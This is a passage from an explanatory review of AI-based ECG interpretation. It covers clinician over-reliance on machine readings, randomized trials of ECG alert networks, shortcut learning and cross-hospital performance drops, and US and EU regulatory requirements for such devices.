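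Records don't show what the doctors would have concluded without the program. An experiment summarised by Lindow and colleagues made that comparison by having internal medicine residents read ECGs with and without a computer's interpretation. Correct interpretations raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68%, while incorrect ones lowered it from 57% to 48%. At those rates, the program would help on average if it were right more than about 38% of the time, but patients whose ECGs it misread would be worse off. Later experiments found the same mixture of benefit and over-reliance with AI advice as this one found with a conventional program.

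### Published rules and printed verdicts

Rule-based programs are only partly transparent, since GE publishes its decision rules but not its measuring code. Chiu and colleagues also cite a physician's guide to Philips's program. Lindow and colleagues knew of no publication that described in detail how a program detects atrial fibrillation on a standard ECG, and could say only that it probably looks for missing P waves and irregular intervals.

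Even a published rule helps little if the doctor does not see it applied. In the Swedish study, the doctor received a statement containing the words "atrial fibrillation" or "atrial flutter". Neither Lindow and colleagues nor Chiu and colleagues describe doctors receiving the rule behind a statement. A doctor would have to look it up in a manual, if the manufacturer had published one.

A missing statement is even harder to interpret. Physicians in Los Angeles added "prolonged QT interval" more often than any other term. Chiu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the program's omission, including a cautious threshold, a faulty measurement, or a rule that suppresses the statement when the ECG has other abnormalities. A doctor reading a report that does not mention the QT interval cannot tell whether the program found it normal or suppressed its finding.

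These studies show that writing a program as rules does not stop doctors from accepting its mistakes. But they are weak evidence against Rudin's proposal, because nobody gave the doctors a readable model. In a fairer test, the program would print its reason beside the result, such as "no P waves found; intervals irregular", and mark the parts of the trace it had analyzed, so that a doctor could look for P waves there. Some doctors would still miss them, since Lindow and colleagues found that several of the false readings were hard to detect. The cardiologists were right in all nine cases referred to them, which suggests that skill in reading the trace matters at least as much as access to the rule.

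The Swedish records also seem to conflict with the distrust of ECG programs that UK clinicians expressed in interviews. Doctors may follow the printed reading even when they say they ignore it, or primary care doctors in Sweden may have trusted it more than the UK clinicians did.

### A trial with fewer deaths

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a deep network that uses an ECG to predict a patient's risk of dying. The trial included 15,965 patients under 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan. For patients in the intervention group, physicians received an AI report, and a warning message if the predicted risk was higher than that of 95% of people in earlier data. About 10% of the hospitals' patients exceeded that threshold.

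Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group died, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the true effect could be substantial or close to zero. Most of the benefit was in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69.

Lin and colleagues could not establish how the alerts reduced deaths. Flagged patients in the intervention group received more intensive care than those in the control group, which may be why fewer of them died. The cardiologist Eric Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that the high-risk patients died of many causes, not just heart attacks and abnormal rhythms. In the control group, a high score predicted death from cancer and sepsis as well as from heart disease. The network seems to have recognised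 very ill patients in general, so their doctors might have learned little about what to treat from a heat map over one wave of the ECG.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the trial randomized individual patients, not physicians. The same physicians could therefore have patients in both groups. If the alerts taught them to recognize high-risk patients, they may have treated control patients better too, and the trial would understate the benefit. The trial would instead overstate the benefit if an alert led to a flagged patient getting an intensive care bed that would otherwise have gone to a control patient.

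Some of the researchers could also profit from the network, because their institution has licensed it to the computer manufacturer Quanta. The researchers have published the training code but not the trained weights, so other hospitals cannot test the same network without the owner's agreement.

### Faster treatment of heart attacks

The ARISE trial, run at the same Taiwanese medical centre between May 2022 and April 2023, tested a network designed to detect heart attacks with ST elevation, in which doctors need to reopen a blocked artery quickly. The American College of Cardiology's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* (2023) reports 21,989 patients in the network group and 22,005 in the usual-care group. According to the medical news service MDedge, the researchers assigned patients to a group by date, and 145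 patients had this kind of heart attack.

The main outcome was the door-to-balloon time, from a patient's arrival until doctors inflate a small balloon to open the artery. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, a review of prospective studies, reports that among patients who came through the emergency department, the median was 82 minutes with the network and 96 without it. The trial was large, but this comparison included only 132 people, 67 with the network and 65 without. The summary service LinksMedicus reports no significant effect on deaths from all causes, but 85 deaths from heart disease with the network and 116 without.

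The network sent its alerts to the cardiologist on duty. About 90% of them were correct, compared with 13% for a conventional Philips program. The review suggests that this accuracy encouraged cardiologists to respond even late at night, and notes that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts in general. If so, the cardiologists responded because the alerts were reliable, without any explanation of the network's reasoning. They could also check each alert by looking for ST elevation on the trace.

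### Screening for weakly pumping hearts

Three randomized trials have tested networks that detect a low ejection fraction. The largest, EAGLE, tested Attia and colleagues' network in 22,641 patients in the United States. Within 90 days, doctors newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients in the intervention group and 1.6% in the control group. Among patients the network flagged, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%.

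Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, ran a similar trial in Taiwan with 13,631 hospital patients whose doctors were not cardiologists. Within 30 days, doctors diagnosed low ejection fraction in 1.5% of the intervention group and 1.1% of the control group. Death rates were similar, at 4.3% and 4.5%. The fall in mortality that Lin and colleagues found therefore does not necessarily extend to other ECG alerts, even in the same hospital.

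The alerts did not lead doctors to order more echocardiograms. Doctors scanned 37% of flagged patients in the intervention group and 43% in the control group. Yet 34.2% of the scans in the intervention group showed a low ejection fraction, compared with 20.2% in the control group. Tsai and colleagues think doctors chose patients more carefully, partly because they consulted cardiologists more often. An alert that reads "high risk" cannot by itself help a doctor choose between two flagged patients, so the doctors must have used other information, which the trial does not identify.

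All of the gain was in milder cases. Among flagged patients, doctors found an ejection fraction of 30% or less in 15 people with alerts and 17 without, and an ejection fraction between 31% and 50% in 64 with alerts and 33 without. This matters because Tsai and colleagues changed the trial's main outcome. They had registered a trial of 84,000 patients that would count ejection fractions of 35% or less over 90 days, but later changed this to 50% or less over 30 days at one hospital. They updated the public registry in October 2024, more than a year after they stopped including patients. They disclose the change and give clinical reasons for it, but the result is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the outcome in advance.

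The third trial, by Adedinsewo and colleagues, tested screening in pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. The review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* reports that diagnoses rose from 2.0% to 4.1%, but another review, *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* (Schots, Pizarro and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant difference. Either result is hard to interpret because women in the intervention group were also examined with a digital stethoscope, and all of them had an echocardiogram at the start, which would reveal more weak hearts even if the network were useless.

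Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined the three trials in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. Screening raised the number of new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), and doctors would have to screen about 204 patients to find one extra case. The paper's text rates the certainty of this evidence as high, but its assessment table rates it low because clinicians knew which patients had AI results and the trials measured different things. The table's rating is more reliable. Ahmed and colleagues updated their search in September 2026 and found no further completed trials, though two are under way.

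A newer trial by Liu and colleagues, also summarised in the review of prospective studies, tested alerts for atrial fibrillation in 520 patients flagged by a network and treated by non-cardiologists. The alerts raised new diagnoses from 36.0% to 47.8% and new anticoagulant prescriptions from 12.0% to 23.3%. The extra prescriptions help patients only if the diagnoses are right, as the 12 Swedish patients show.

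### What the clinicians saw

Published descriptions of these trials mention alerts and advice, but no heat maps, counterfactuals or other reasons for an individual result.

| Trial | What clinicians received | Whether they could check the result on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | A positive or negative result, with advice to consider an echocardiogram if positive | No |
| Lin and colleagues | A report, and a warning if the patient was at high risk of death | No |
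| ARISE | An alert to the cardiologist on duty | Yes, by looking for ST elevation |
| Tsai and colleagues | An on-screen alert that the patient was at high risk | No |

EAGLE came closest to offering an explanation. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, its report included a brief description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions. The description covered the algorithm in general and did not explain why a particular patient's result was positive. Doctors also received emails, and *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reports that the reminders came weekly if they took no action. These reminders may account for part of the effect.

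The trials therefore show that doctors will act on an unexplained result, and that patients can benefit when they do. This supports the view that doctors can trust a validated model without an explanation. However, no trial compared alerts with and without explanations, so explanations might still add something. Many doctors did not act on the alerts. In Tsai and colleagues' trial, nearly two-thirds of flagged patients had no echocardiogram. A good explanation might have persuaded more doctors to order one, or helped them dismiss false alarms.

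### What a trial can and cannot warrant

If a randomized trial shows that patients do better on average when a hospital uses a network, the hospital has reason to adopt a policy of using it for similar patients, with similar arrangements for acting on its results. By London's argument, the doctors do not need to know why the network works.

A doctor can infer little about an individual patient from that average. In Tsai and colleagues' trial, about two-thirds of the flagged patients in the intervention group who had an echocardiogram did not have a low ejection fraction. Shaulian and colleagues advise doctors to treat a positive result as a prompt for review and further testing, not as a diagnosis.

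A model that performs well in one hospital may also perform worse in another. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* notes that researchers have run most prospective studies where they developed the model. One network for detecting an ejection fraction of 35% or less found 92.6% of cases at its original hospital but only 63.6% elsewhere. Its AUROC fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.95, so it still ranked patients well, but the threshold chosen at the original hospital was wrong for the new one. Another model, which predicts death within five years, correctly predicted survival for 75.8% of survivors at its original hospital but only 32.8% in the UK Biobank.

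Trials are also poor at exposing shortcuts. Chen, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, warn that a network may rely on traces of the recording device, signal filtering or local hospital practice instead of disease. Suppose a hospital uses one type of ECG machine mainly for its sickest patients, and a network has learned to recognise that machine's electrical noise. The network would predict deaths fairly well there, and alerts based on it might save lives in a trial. If the hospital then bought the same machine for every ward, the network would start to flag healthy patients, a problem that the trial's result would not have revealed.

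A trial at several hospitals with different equipment would make a shortcut more likely to show up as poor performance. It would not identify the cause, but faithful explanations could help developers find it. After the trial, hospitals can keep comparing the network's results with echocardiograms and deaths, which would catch a failure whatever its cause.

Few uses of ECG networks have evidence from clinical trials. Chen and colleagues consider the evidence most advanced for detecting heart attacks with ST elevation and screening for a low ejection fraction. They place three other uses at an earlier stage, where researchers have mostly tested models on stored ECGs: detecting blocked arteries without clear ST elevation, predicting future atrial fibrillation and detecting valve disease. Doctors cannot yet base their trust in these three uses on clinical trials.

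### What regulators require

Regulators in the United States and the European Union treat ECG algorithms as medical devices. Schots and colleagues describe a new technical standard, 80601-2-86, that sets out how to test ECG algorithms according to their intended use. They also report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 60 AI devices for heart care by 2022, up from five in 2016.

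The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from US device regulation if professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses a signal from a device such as an ECG machine, so a program that reads the trace is a medical device whether it uses a readable rule, such as a threshold on the PR interval, or a deep network.

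Many moderate-risk devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker must supply evidence of performance but does not usually need a randomized trial. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding transparency principles that encourage makers to tell users about a device's performance, limitations and, where possible, logic. The principles do not require an explanation of every result.

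In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation before a device goes on sale, though for most software this need not include a randomized trial. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that an outside body must assess. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight and lists over-reliance as a danger that overseers should be aware of. The Act does not prescribe a kind of model or require a heat map, so a maker could try to meet these duties with either a readable model or a well-documented network.

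These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. The following month it also proposed that the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to medical devices, which would be regulated mainly under device law.
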